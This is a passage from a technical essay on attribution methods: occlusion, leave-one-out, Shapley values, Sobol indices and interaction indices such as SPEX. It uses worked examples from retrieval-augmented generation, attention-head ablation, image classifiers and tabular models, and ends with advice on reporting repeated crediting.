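A real prompt can easily contain both patterns. Suppose the passage about the film appears once, but two websites carry the same biography of Temple. The answer then requires the film passage and at least one of the biographies. Leave-one-out gives the film passage 0.8 and each biography 0, which adds up to the total effect of 0.8. The Shapley values are about 0.53 for the film passage and 0.13 for each biography.

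This matters to Patel and colleagues because they want AI search companies to pay publishers according to what their pages contribute to answers. If a company divided a fixed budget in proportion to the leave-one-out scores, the film site would get all of it. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same question tend to have this kind of overlap in their content.

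The output scale matters here too. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) measure the log-probability of the model's original answer, which is the sum of its words' log-probabilities. Suppose an answer states two unrelated facts, and each passage raises the probability of its own fact from 0.1 to 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.81 with both passages, 0.09 with one and 0.01 with neither. Each passage scores 0.72, and the sum of 1.44 exceeds the total effect of 0.80. In natural logarithms, each passage scores 2.2 and the total effect is 4.4, so the excess disappears. The logarithm doesn't help with the Temple question, because the two passages support the same fact.

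Nematov and colleagues write that the Shapley axioms generally fail in this setting because the log-probability is not additive. This confuses two meanings of "additive". The additivity axiom concerns sums of two different functions v and does not require the documents' contributions to add up.

### Leave-one-out against Shapley scores

Patel and colleagues tested leave-one-out on about 100 questions each from HotPotQA, MuSiQUE and MS MARCO. Each question had six candidate sources, and two people marked which were relevant. For each question, the researchers took as many top-scoring sources as there were relevant ones. They compared this set with the relevant sources using the Jaccard index, the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. The main results come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model. Another run of the model scored each answer's quality from 0 to 1,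 and that score served as v(S).

On HotPotQA, leave-one-out had a Jaccard index of 0.52. Removing single sentences instead of whole sources lowered it to 0.26 and used more than three times as much text. If two of the six sources are relevant, choosing two at random averages 0.24, so the sentence scores may have been little better than guessing. The researchers' own method, MaxShapley, scored 0.83 on a sample of 30 HotPotQA questions and outperformed leave-one-out on all three datasets.

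Repeated crediting probably does not explain the gap. The Jaccard index depends only on which sources rank highest, and when an answer needs two passages, leave-one-out puts those two at the top. Redundancy among the relevant sources is a more likely cause.

Errors in the quality scores may also have contributed. In one example, the model wrote two nearly identical answers to a question about whether the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist. The answer based on four relevant sources received 0.3 in all ten gradings. The other, written with an irrelevant fifth source in the prompt, received 1.0 every time. If the prompt had contained only those five sources, the irrelevant one would have had a leave-one-out score of 0.7. An exact Shapley value for one of six sources averages 32 comparisons, so a single wrong grade affects it less.

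MaxShapley avoids regrading answers by using a language model to split the answer into key points and rate, from 0 to 1, how well each source supports each point. The value v(S) of a selection S of sources is the average, over the key points, of the best rating among those sources. This makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. Suppose two sources support the only key point with ratings of 1.0 and 0.7. They split the 0.7 that both cover, and the higher-rated source also gets the remaining 0.3, so their Shapley values are 0.65 and 0.35. Leave-one-out on the same v would give them 0.3 and 0.

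On the MuSiQUE questions, MaxShapley had a Jaccard index of 0.88 and used 5.4% as much text as exact Shapley values. But the two methods divide different quantities. The best-rating rule cannot represent two passages that support a key point only together. MaxShapley handles the Temple question by treating its two facts as separate key points, so the result depends on how the language model splits up the answer.

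Nematov and colleagues compared leave-one-out and several approximations with exact Shapley values. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, each with ten documents, five of them relevant. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with three to eight billion parameters. Exact Shapley values need 1,024 evaluations per question, while leave-one-out needs 11. According to Patel and colleagues, Kernel SHAP was the most accurate and efficient of the approximations. Nematov and colleagues conclude that redundant and complementary documents remain a serious difficulty for such methods.

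One of their tests is to find the k documents that cause the largest drop when removed together. Leave-one-out is exact when k is 1, but with larger k it can miss a pair of duplicates.

### Components inside a model

Researchers also ablate, or remove, parts of the model to find out what each part does. For example, they might replace the output of one attention head, a small unit that moves information between words, with its average over many other texts. Here the variables are the model's components, and v(S) is the model's output when only the components in S work normally.

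If one head finds a name and a later head copies it into the answer, removing either head stops the copying, so each receives full credit for it, as in the product model.

The opposite error, undercounting, is also common, because other components can take over for the one removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy "Mary" into the answer. When they disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer in a language model often led a later layer to compensate. This happened even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off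 units during training and could have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

A backup component, unlike a duplicate, works only when the main component fails. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right name. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 2 if A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by only 1, and removing B changes nothing, so the ablation scores are 1 and 0, while the total effect is 3. The independent effects are 3 and 2, and the joint effect is −2.

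The Shapley values are 2 for A and 1 for B. They sum to the full output of 3, but B gets a third of the credit even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. Neither set of scores shows that A supplies all 3 points there. An analyst can find that out by measuring each head's output without removing anything.

The same comparison applies to larger systems. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) measures how much information the scores from a set of search components, called retrievers, give about which passages are useful. It reports both how much each retriever adds to all the others, which is near zero for a redundant one, and Shapley values, which add up to the value of the whole set.

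### Shares of the variance

Engineers face the same counting problem when they simulate physical systems, such as aircraft, without knowing the exact inputs. To find which inputs cause most of the variation in the result, they let all the inputs vary and divide up the variance of the output, rather than explaining one output.

If the inputs are independent, the function splits into a constant, a part for each input and a part for each group of inputs. The variances of these parts add up to the overall variance. Write V(S) for the variance of the part that belongs to group S. The first-order Sobol index of input i is V({i}) divided by the overall variance. Its total Sobol index also includes every interaction that involves i:

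total index of i = Σ V(S) / (overall variance), over all S that contain i.

This is the occlusion formula with variances in place of joint effects. Goda (2020) notes in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* that adding up these indices counts each V(S) once for every input in the group. The Shapley effect instead divides V(S) equally among those inputs, so the Shapley effects add up to the total variance.

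If f = X1X2 and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the output also has variance 1. Knowing only one input leaves the expected output at 0, because the other input averages 0. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, and all the variance comes from the interaction. Each input has a total index of 1 and a Shapley effect of 1/2. The table adds three other functions and gives every number as a fraction of the output variance. In the last two rows, each input is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1.

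| Function | First-order indices | Total indices | Sum of total indices | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| X1X2, mean 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| X1 AND X2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| X1 OR X2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Occlusion at (1, 1) overstates the total for AND and understates it for OR, but the total indices overstate it for both. A variance cannot be negative, so the total indices of independent inputs always add up to at least 1. For the same reason, they don't show whether inputs reinforce or substitute for each other.

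Total indices depend on the assumed range of the inputs, just as occlusion scores depend on the replacement values. If the inputs of X1X2 have a mean of 3 instead of 0, each total index falls from 1 to 10/19, or about 0.53, and the sum is only slightly above 1. The formula is the same, but most of the variation now comes from the inputs' separate effects.

Dividing joint effects equally takes little computation here. Goda's algorithm draws two random sets of input values and switches from the first set to the second one input at a time, in random order. Each pass takes d + 1 model runs for d inputs and updates the estimate of every Shapley effect. A standard method for estimating total indices needs the same number of runs per sample. However, Goda notes that more evenly spaced samples, which can speed up the estimation of total indices, are unlikely to help as much with Shapley effects.

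When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices no longer represent percentages of the variance, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. Shapley effects still add up to 1, but they mix interaction with correlation and can credit an input that has no effect on the output. Monteiro and colleagues study whether a system fails, meaning its output exceeds some limit. Reducing the output to a yes-or-no result can create interactions even if the output itself is a simple sum, because one input may cause a failure only when another is already high.

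### Sobol indices for photographs

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) adapted total indices to explain image classifiers. They divided a photograph into an 11 × 11 grid and gave each of the 121 cells a random number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the cell fades towards a baseline colour. They then ran the classifier on many faded copies, 3,936 per image in the standard setting. A cell's total index measures how much of the variation in the class score involves that cell.

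The researchers also compared first-order and total indices. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered mainly in combination with an eye, an effect that only the total index could detect.

An occlusion score includes every joint effect that involves the occluded region, so it is closer to a total index than to a first-order index. Fel and colleagues describe occlusion as failing to account for interactions and, misleadingly, liken it to a first-order index. Their example of two facial features that matter little separately but a lot together is a case of redundancy.

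Total indices also credit interactions repeatedly, but less than occlusion scores do. Suppose the output depends on a single joint effect among s cells, and random masks keep or remove each cell with equal probability. Each cell has a total index of 2^(s−1)/(2^s − 1). The indices add up to 4/3 for two cells and about 5 for ten, whereas the occlusion scores for ten cells add up to ten times the total effect. Random masking reduces the repetition because some of the group's variation appears in the first-order parts and in smaller groups.

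Fel and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 photographs and four networks by removing pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers are better because they indicate a faster fall.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
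| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

Occlusion did worse than removing pixels at random on every network. Repeated crediting can't be the main reason, because the Sobol method also does it and did best. More plausibly, the Sobol method does better because it fades many cells at once, so it can detect regions whose removal has little effect on the output while the rest of the object remains. Part of the difference could also come from the random order, since scattered grey pixels disrupt an image more than a single grey block does. But the Sobol maps also highlight whole regions, and they beat the random order easily.

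The result reversed for text. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, the researchers deleted up to 20 words in order of importance. With the language model BERT, occlusion scored 0.531 (lower is better), total indices scored 0.662, and a version that takes its positive or negative signs from occlusion scored 0.598. The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, which often destroyed the evidence for the review's sentiment. When the researchers removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527, about the same as occlusion. In these tests, the number of parts missing at once therefore mattered more than how the method divided joint effects.

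A good deletion score does not make an attribution map useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis (2024), reports that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple cases but helped them little in complex ones.

### Dropping a column and retraining

An analyst can also ask how much a column of data matters to prediction in general. The usual procedure, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, is to train a model on all the columns, train another without column i, and compare their average errors on new data. Unlike occlusion, this involves retraining, so the new model can learn to use the remaining columns in place of the missing one.

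Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that this score equals the total Sobol index before division by the overall variance, if both models are the best possible predictors and the error is squared. Suppose the outcome is X1X2 plus noise, with the same independent inputs as before. Without X1, the best prediction is always 0, and the average squared error rises by 1. The same happens without X2, so each column scores 1, although the two together reduce the error by only 1.

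The Shapley version takes the usual weighted average of how much column i reduces the error when added to each selection of the other columns. For X1X2, a column reduces the error by 0 when added first and by 1 when added second, so its Shapley importance is 1/2. Exact calculation takes even more computation than for a single prediction, because each selection of columns requires training a new model rather than rerunning an existing one.

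Correlated columns can cause errors in either direction, even if the outcome is a plain sum. Let the outcome be X1 + X2 plus noise, where each column has a variance of 1:

| Correlation | Score of each column | Sum of the scores | Variance explained by both | Shapley importance of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

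At a correlation of 0.9, either column can nearly replace the other, so the scores sum to far less than the total. At −0.9, the columns almost cancel out. X1 alone predicts the sum poorly because a high X1 usually comes with a low X2, and it explains only 0.01 of the variance. Together the columns determine the sum exactly, apart from the noise. They therefore have a large positive joint effect even though the formula contains no interaction, and each column's score includes all of that effect.

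Du and colleagues think leave-one-covariate-out works well for choosing which data to collect or keep, where a column that adds nothing new should get a low score. They object to using it to identify which columns carry the information behind a prediction. If two columns are identical, both score zero, however strongly the outcome depends on them.

Their alternative first converts the columns into independent hidden variables. It gives each hidden variable its unnormalised total index, then passes the scores back to the columns according to how strongly each column varies with each hidden variable. In a linear regression with standardised, normally distributed columns, the results add up to the variance the regression explains. But two identical columns each receive all of their shared contribution, so the scores sum to twice the explained variance instead of zero. Du and colleagues accept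 this because they want to show every column that carries the signal, and they warn against reading a high score as evidence that the column is indispensable. The scores also exceed the explained variance when the hidden variables interact, because the method counts each interaction once for every hidden variable involved.

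## How can joint effects be reported without repeated crediting?

If occlusion scores add up to more than the total effect, an analyst could shrink them until their sum matches it. This needs only the one extra run that measures the total effect, but it discards information. Other remedies leave the scores unchanged and report joint effects beside them. For a table of twenty columns, these remedies need anywhere from one extra run to more than a million.

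### Shrinking the scores to fit

R Documentation's *Explanation of predictions on instance and model level* describes a setting called normalizeTo in the R package for the 2008 prediction-difference method. The setting rescales the scores so that their absolute values add up to a number the analyst chooses. The manual lists 100 as a common choice in areas such as medicine. By default, the package does not rescale.

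Under the rule C = A1 and (A2 equals A3), the record (1, 0, 0) has three occlusion scores of 1/2 and a total effect of 3/4. Rescaling the scores to add up to 3/4 gives 1/4 each. The sum is now correct, but the attributes still tie because multiplying every score by the same number keeps their proportions. Their Shapley values are 1/3 for A1 and 5/24 each for A2 and A3. Rescaling also hides the fact that the original scores added up to 3/4 more than the total effect.

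Rescaling gives the Shapley values when every nonzero effect involves the same number of variables, s, because each occlusion score is then s times the corresponding Shapley value. In the product model, s is 2. Rescaling fails when groups of different sizes contribute. In the study room, it changes the occlusion scores from 5, 2 and 2 to about 2.8, 1.1 and 1.1, so the book gets less credit than the 3 points it produces alone.

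The rescaled numbers also lose their counterfactual meaning. The absolute scores in the cancer patient's chart add up to 112.8, so rescaling them to 100 turns the 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing into 27.3. The new number is neither the drop in risk from restoring normal swallowing nor a share of her risk.

### Publishing the excess

Calculating the excess takes only one more model run than calculating the scores, and that run uses the empty input. If the scores are averaged over several replacement values, the output for the empty input also has to be averaged over several runs.

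Sarpong and Commey list a completeness check among the ways to evaluate an attribution, and note that it is trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom. The check is informative for occlusion because the result is not known in advance. A nonzero excess proves that the model has joint effects for this input and these replacement values. Its sign shows whether positive or negative joint effects dominate when each effect among |S| variables is weighted by |S| − 1.

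The excess does not show which groups produced it. Four separate pairs, each with a joint effect of 1, give a total effect of 4 and an excess of 4. A single group of three with a joint effect of 2, plus independent effects totaling 2, gives the same two figures. An excess of zero does not rule out joint effects, since positive and negative ones can cancel. The total effect may also be distorted, because measuring it means removing the whole input.

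### Removing variables in pairs

To find out which variables act together, an analyst can remove them together. Let a_ij be the drop in output when i and j are both missing. The pair test compares this with the two separate scores:

a_i + a_j − a_ij.

Effects that involve both variables are in a_i and again in a_j, but a_ij, like a patch's score, includes them only once. Effects that involve just one of the two cancel, which leaves

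a_i + a_j − a_ij = Σ d(S), over all S that contain both i and j.

Fumagalli and colleagues call this the full interaction effect of the pair. Computing the single-variable scores already produces three of the four outputs it needs, so each pair requires one more run. Testing every pair among a hundred columns takes 4,950 more runs.

The test can be informative even without those runs. The cancer patient's scores for difficulty swallowing and age add up to 59.5 points. Her risk is 31.9 points, so removing both variables cannot lower it by more than that. At least 27.6 points must therefore come, on balance, from effects that involve both variables.

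Prediction difference has the same kind of interaction score, because the identity also holds when v is an average. In the Boolean example, removing A2 and A3 together lowers the average output from 1 to 1/2, so the pair scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. Removing A1 with either of the others lowers the average output to 1/4, so those pairs score 1/4. The highest pair score correctly identifies A2 and A3 as the attributes that the rule compares, although the single-variable scores were all equal.

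It still credits the same joint effect repeatedly, though. In the study room, removing the book and the desk takes the output from 5 to 0, which gives a score of 5 + 2 − 5 = 2. The book and the lamp also score 2. Removing the desk and the lamp takes the output from 5 to 3, which gives a score of 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The three scores sum to 6, although the model's only joint effect is worth 2 and requires all three objects.

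The repetition grows quickly with the size of the group, because s variables form s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If ten variables have a single joint effect, that effect is included in ten occlusion scores and 45 pair scores.

To check for larger groups, the analyst can measure the same pair in the empty input, which gives d({i, j}) alone. In the study room this is 0 for every pair, and the gap between 0 and 2 shows that some larger group contributes. The analyst can then test three variables at once by adding their separate scores, subtracting the three pair removals and adding the triple removal. For the study room this gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, measuring the interaction of s variables this way takes 2^s outputs, so three variables need eight and ten need 1,024.

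### Giving each group its own score

The most direct remedy is to list the joint effects themselves. For the study room, the list has two nonzero entries, 3 for the book and 2 for the three objects together. The entries reproduce every output, but a list for n variables can have up to 2^n − 1 entries, and calculating them all takes 2^n runs.

Interaction indices shorten the list by setting a maximum group size, ℓ, and sharing out the effects of larger groups. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves every d(T) for a group smaller than ℓ unchanged. A group T with exactly ℓ members receives

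Σ d(S) / C(|S|, ℓ), over all S that contain T,

where C(|S|, ℓ) is the number of groups of size ℓ inside S. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give this formula among several conversions between indices. With ℓ = 2, the study room's triple effect goes to three pairs, which get 2/3 each, and the book keeps its 3.

In n-Shapley values with a maximum size of two, a pair receives Σ d(S)/(|S| − 1), which is 1 for every pair in the study room. The pair scores sum to 3, but the effect is only 2, so the method lowers the individual scores to compensate. Each variable's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. For the desk, this is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3.

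| Report | Book | Desk | Lamp | Each of the three pairs | All three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 9 |
| Pair test | – | – | – | 2 | – | 6 |
| Joint effects d(S) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, ℓ = 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | – | 5 |
| n-Shapley, up to pairs | 8/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | – | 5 |

The last three rows are all complete, but the last two give the desk different scores. The Shapley-Taylor score correctly shows that the desk does nothing alone. The n-Shapley value of −1/3 doesn't measure the desk's effect alone, but it helps the scores predict outputs. When only the book and the desk are present, the true output is 3. The relevant scores add up to 3.33 for n-Shapley and 3.67 for Shapley-Taylor.

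According to *TT-FSI* (2026), a third index, Faithful Shapley interactions, consists of the scores for groups up to size ℓ that predict v with the least error, with the selections weighted as in the Shapley value. In the study room example, these scores happen to equal the n-Shapley values. *TT-FSI* reports that the usual calculation requires too much computation to be practical from about 15 variables.

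Calculating any of these indices exactly requires the output for every selection of variables, as with the Shapley value. The report also gets long. For a hundred variables, an index that covers groups of up to three has 166,750 entries.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, reduce what the reader has to take in by breaking down one variable's score at a time. Their method divides the score into the variable's independent effect and the influence of every other variable on it, and the parts add up to the original score. They designed it for any attribution method. Applying their definition to occlusion gives

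a_i = d({i}) + (a part for each other variable j), where j's part is Σ d(S)/(|S| − 1), over all S that contain i and j.

The book's score of 5 then splits into 3 of its own, 1 that depends on the desk and 1 that depends on the lamp. The desk's score of 2 splits into 0 of its own and 1 that depends on each of the others. The scores still add up to 9, so the repeated crediting remains, but the split shows which part of each score is shared with other variables and keeps the correct counterfactual. Calculating it exactly takes as much computation as calculating the Shapley value.

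Sometimes the analyst already has a group of inputs in mind, such as the words of an idiom. Zheng and colleagues give a group S the fraction |S|/|T| of the effect of every set T that contains all of S. If a model recognises heavy rain only when all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs" are present, the two tokens that make up "raining" together get two fifths of that effect. The group's share differs from the sum of its tokens' Shapley values whenever some effect involves only part of the group. Zheng and colleagues use this difference to judge whether the group is a natural unit, and they tested the method on text, images and Go positions.

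### Searching for a few large effects

Most possible joint effects may be close to zero, in which case an analyst could look for the large ones without running the model on every selection of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) did this for inputs with up to about a thousand parts, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to about twenty.

Kang and colleagues estimate Fourier coefficients rather than estimating d(S) directly, because direct estimation magnifies small errors in the outputs too much. The joint effect of ten variables is an alternating sum of 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error, the typical error of the sum is 32 times as large. The Fourier coefficient for a group is half the difference between the average output when an even number of its variables are present and the average output when an odd number are. Averaging keeps the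 errors small, and a formula then converts the coefficients into joint effects.

The search borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels:

1. Run the model on selections arranged so that each calculation gives the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. Shift the selections in a planned way. The large coefficient changes sign in a pattern that identifies its group.
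3. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search the remaining sums again.

A hundred variables have about 79 million possible interactions of up to five variables each. The search takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions of this size. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets by predicting the model's output on 10,000 random selections per input. For long inputs, the predictions were up to 20% more faithful than those from methods that score variables separately.

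In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Another example used a trolley problem changed so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

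Twenty thousand runs is still a lot for a large language model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. It runs the model on random selections, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On film reviews and captioned images, an explanation with about 200 coefficients was as faithful as the full ensemble. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced outputs roughly 15% to 25% more faithfully than an additive model fitted to the same kind of data.

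Trees suit this task because they find interactions in larger groups of variables by first finding them in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues checked 20 inputs from each of two tasks and found that dropping one variable from a group with a large coefficient left a group that also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. This regularity may come partly from the Fourier description, in which the study room's triple effect produces equally large coefficients for the triple, every pair and every single object, even though there are no joint effects among pairs. The trees performed poorly on artificial functions without this regularity.

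A later method, ProxySHAP, calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions exactly for the trees and can then correct for the trees' errors. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports better approximations than ProxySPEX with both few and many runs. For pairs, it recommends the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 variables or far more runs than variables. The models explained in its tabular tests were often tree ensembles themselves, which may have favoured a tree-based method.

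### Are there really only a few?

All these searches depend on sparsity, meaning that a few effects account for nearly all of the output. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without it.

Several research groups have looked for sparse effects in trained networks, using Zheng and colleagues' description, which includes both AND and OR effects. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) calculated every possible effect for 100 inputs and typically found no more than about 50 of noticeable size per input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) found sparse effects in image classifiers, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes, and sparsity stayed fairly stable as models grew.

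*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates a proof that sparsity follows from three conditions. The model must have no joint effects among very large groups of variables, its average confidence must not fall as more variables become visible, and its confidence must stay fairly stable when some variables are hidden. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) adds that, under such conditions, the few remaining effects can approximate the output for every selection of variables.

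This evidence is encouraging, but it does not directly test inputs with hundreds of words, because calculating every effect is feasible only for a modest number of variables. The AND-OR method also searches for the split between AND and OR effects that makes the list as sparse as possible, so a model can have few effects in that description but many nonzero values of d(S). For example, if any one of five copies is enough for the full output, there is a single OR effect, but all 31 groups have a d(S) of 1 or −1.

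The number of effects to report also depends on the output scale. If a risk starts at 1 and doubles with each of five risk factors, all 31 groups of factors have an effect of exactly 1, but on a logarithmic scale only the five effects of individual factors remain. For a model like this, changing the scale can shorten the report much more than any search would.

### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Studies would report the output, the variables, the replacement values, the sampling design, and the number of runs and random seeds. They would also state which axioms the method does and does not satisfy, and any changes made for display, such as taking absolute values, clipping, smoothing or rescaling. The remaining items are evidence that the scores depend on what the model has learned, a measure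 of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

For occlusion, a statement that completeness fails is less useful than the size of the failure. The sum of the unscaled scores, the total effect and the excess should therefore appear beside the chart. The cancer patient's chart could carry the following note:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Output | QCancer's predicted risk, in percentage points |
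| Variables | Six risk factors, each removed separately |
| Replacement | One fixed set of values, from a healthy 40-year-old woman |
| Display | Signed scores, not rescaled |
| Sum of the scores | 108.4 |
| Total effect | At most 31.9; one more run would give the exact figure |
| Excess | At least 76.5 |
| Meaning of a score | Change in predicted risk when only that factor changes |
| Known weaknesses | Counts joint effects repeatedly; can miss factors that duplicate one another |

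Such a note also helps when two explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same variables and treat missing values the same way, and then checking how much of the difference is sampling error. If occlusion and the Shapley value still differ after those checks, it is because they credit joint effects differently.

When the excess is large, the pair tests are also worth publishing, with a warning that they count the joint effects of larger groups repeatedly. With only six risk factors, an analyst can go further by running the algorithm 64 times and listing all 63 independent and joint effects.
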